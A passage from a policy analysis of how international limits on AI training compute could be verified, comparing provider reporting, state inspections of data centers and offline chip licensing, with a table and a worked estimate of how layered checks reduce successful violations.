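Governments could rely on their own inspectors instead of providers. Inspectors don't profit from the customer and can check the data centers of companies such as Google and Meta. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts. That is few enough to visit regularly, though the number has probably grown since 2023.

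Visits alone would miss most short runs. If inspectors visited each site once a year on an unpredictable day, they would have about a 3 percent chance of arriving during a particular twelve-day run. To catch 90 percent of such runs in progress, they would have to visit each site about every 13 days, which is roughly 36,000 visits a year across 1,325 sites. A violator could also put a thousand chips in a building too small to be on the list.

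An agreement could not easily rely on providers' records or inspections alone. Providers watch their machines all the time, so inspectors could use their records to learn what happened between visits. Inspectors could also check whether providers kept honest records, for instance by comparing them with electricity bills.

Controls built into chips could work even where nobody monitors them. Under offline licensing, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes, a chip would perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until its owner obtained a new license, with no internet connection needed. If several rival governments had to approve each license, no single government could keep its own chips running for a forbidden project without breaking the control. Providers and national regulators offer no comparable protection against a state.

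The technology is not ready for that role. The paper estimates that a version in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. However, a well-funded opponent could tamper with it. Secure hardware would take several years of research, and neither version would help with old chips that nobody could update.

A license would also limit good and bad work alike. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up an allowance of 10^21 in less than twelve days, whether it was running a hospital's chatbot or doing a thousandth of a forbidden training run. Somebody would have to decide which owners deserved a renewal, and would need customer checks to learn who was using the chips and why.

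| | Cloud customers | Developers with their own data centers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputized providers | Good for large runs, doubtful near 10^24 operations | Weak, because the firm reports on itself | Very weak |
| State inspectors | Useful for checking providers' records | Good if visits are frequent | Only where the government lets them in |
| Controls in chips | Good with new chips and customer checks | Good with new chips | Possibly good, if no state can issue licenses alone |

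Combining provider checks, inspections and chip controls could considerably reduce the number of violations that succeed. Suppose providers catch 90 percent of attempts, inspectors catch half of those that providers miss, and chip controls stop half of the rest. Then 2.5 percent of attempts would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 22 percent, compared with 65 percent if providers acted alone.

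That calculation assumes each safeguard works as well on attempts the others miss as it does on the rest. A developer who buys a thousand used chips and puts them in an old factory has no cloud provider to report the run. Inspectors who choose sites from providers' records would never visit the factory, and the chips might be too old to need a license.
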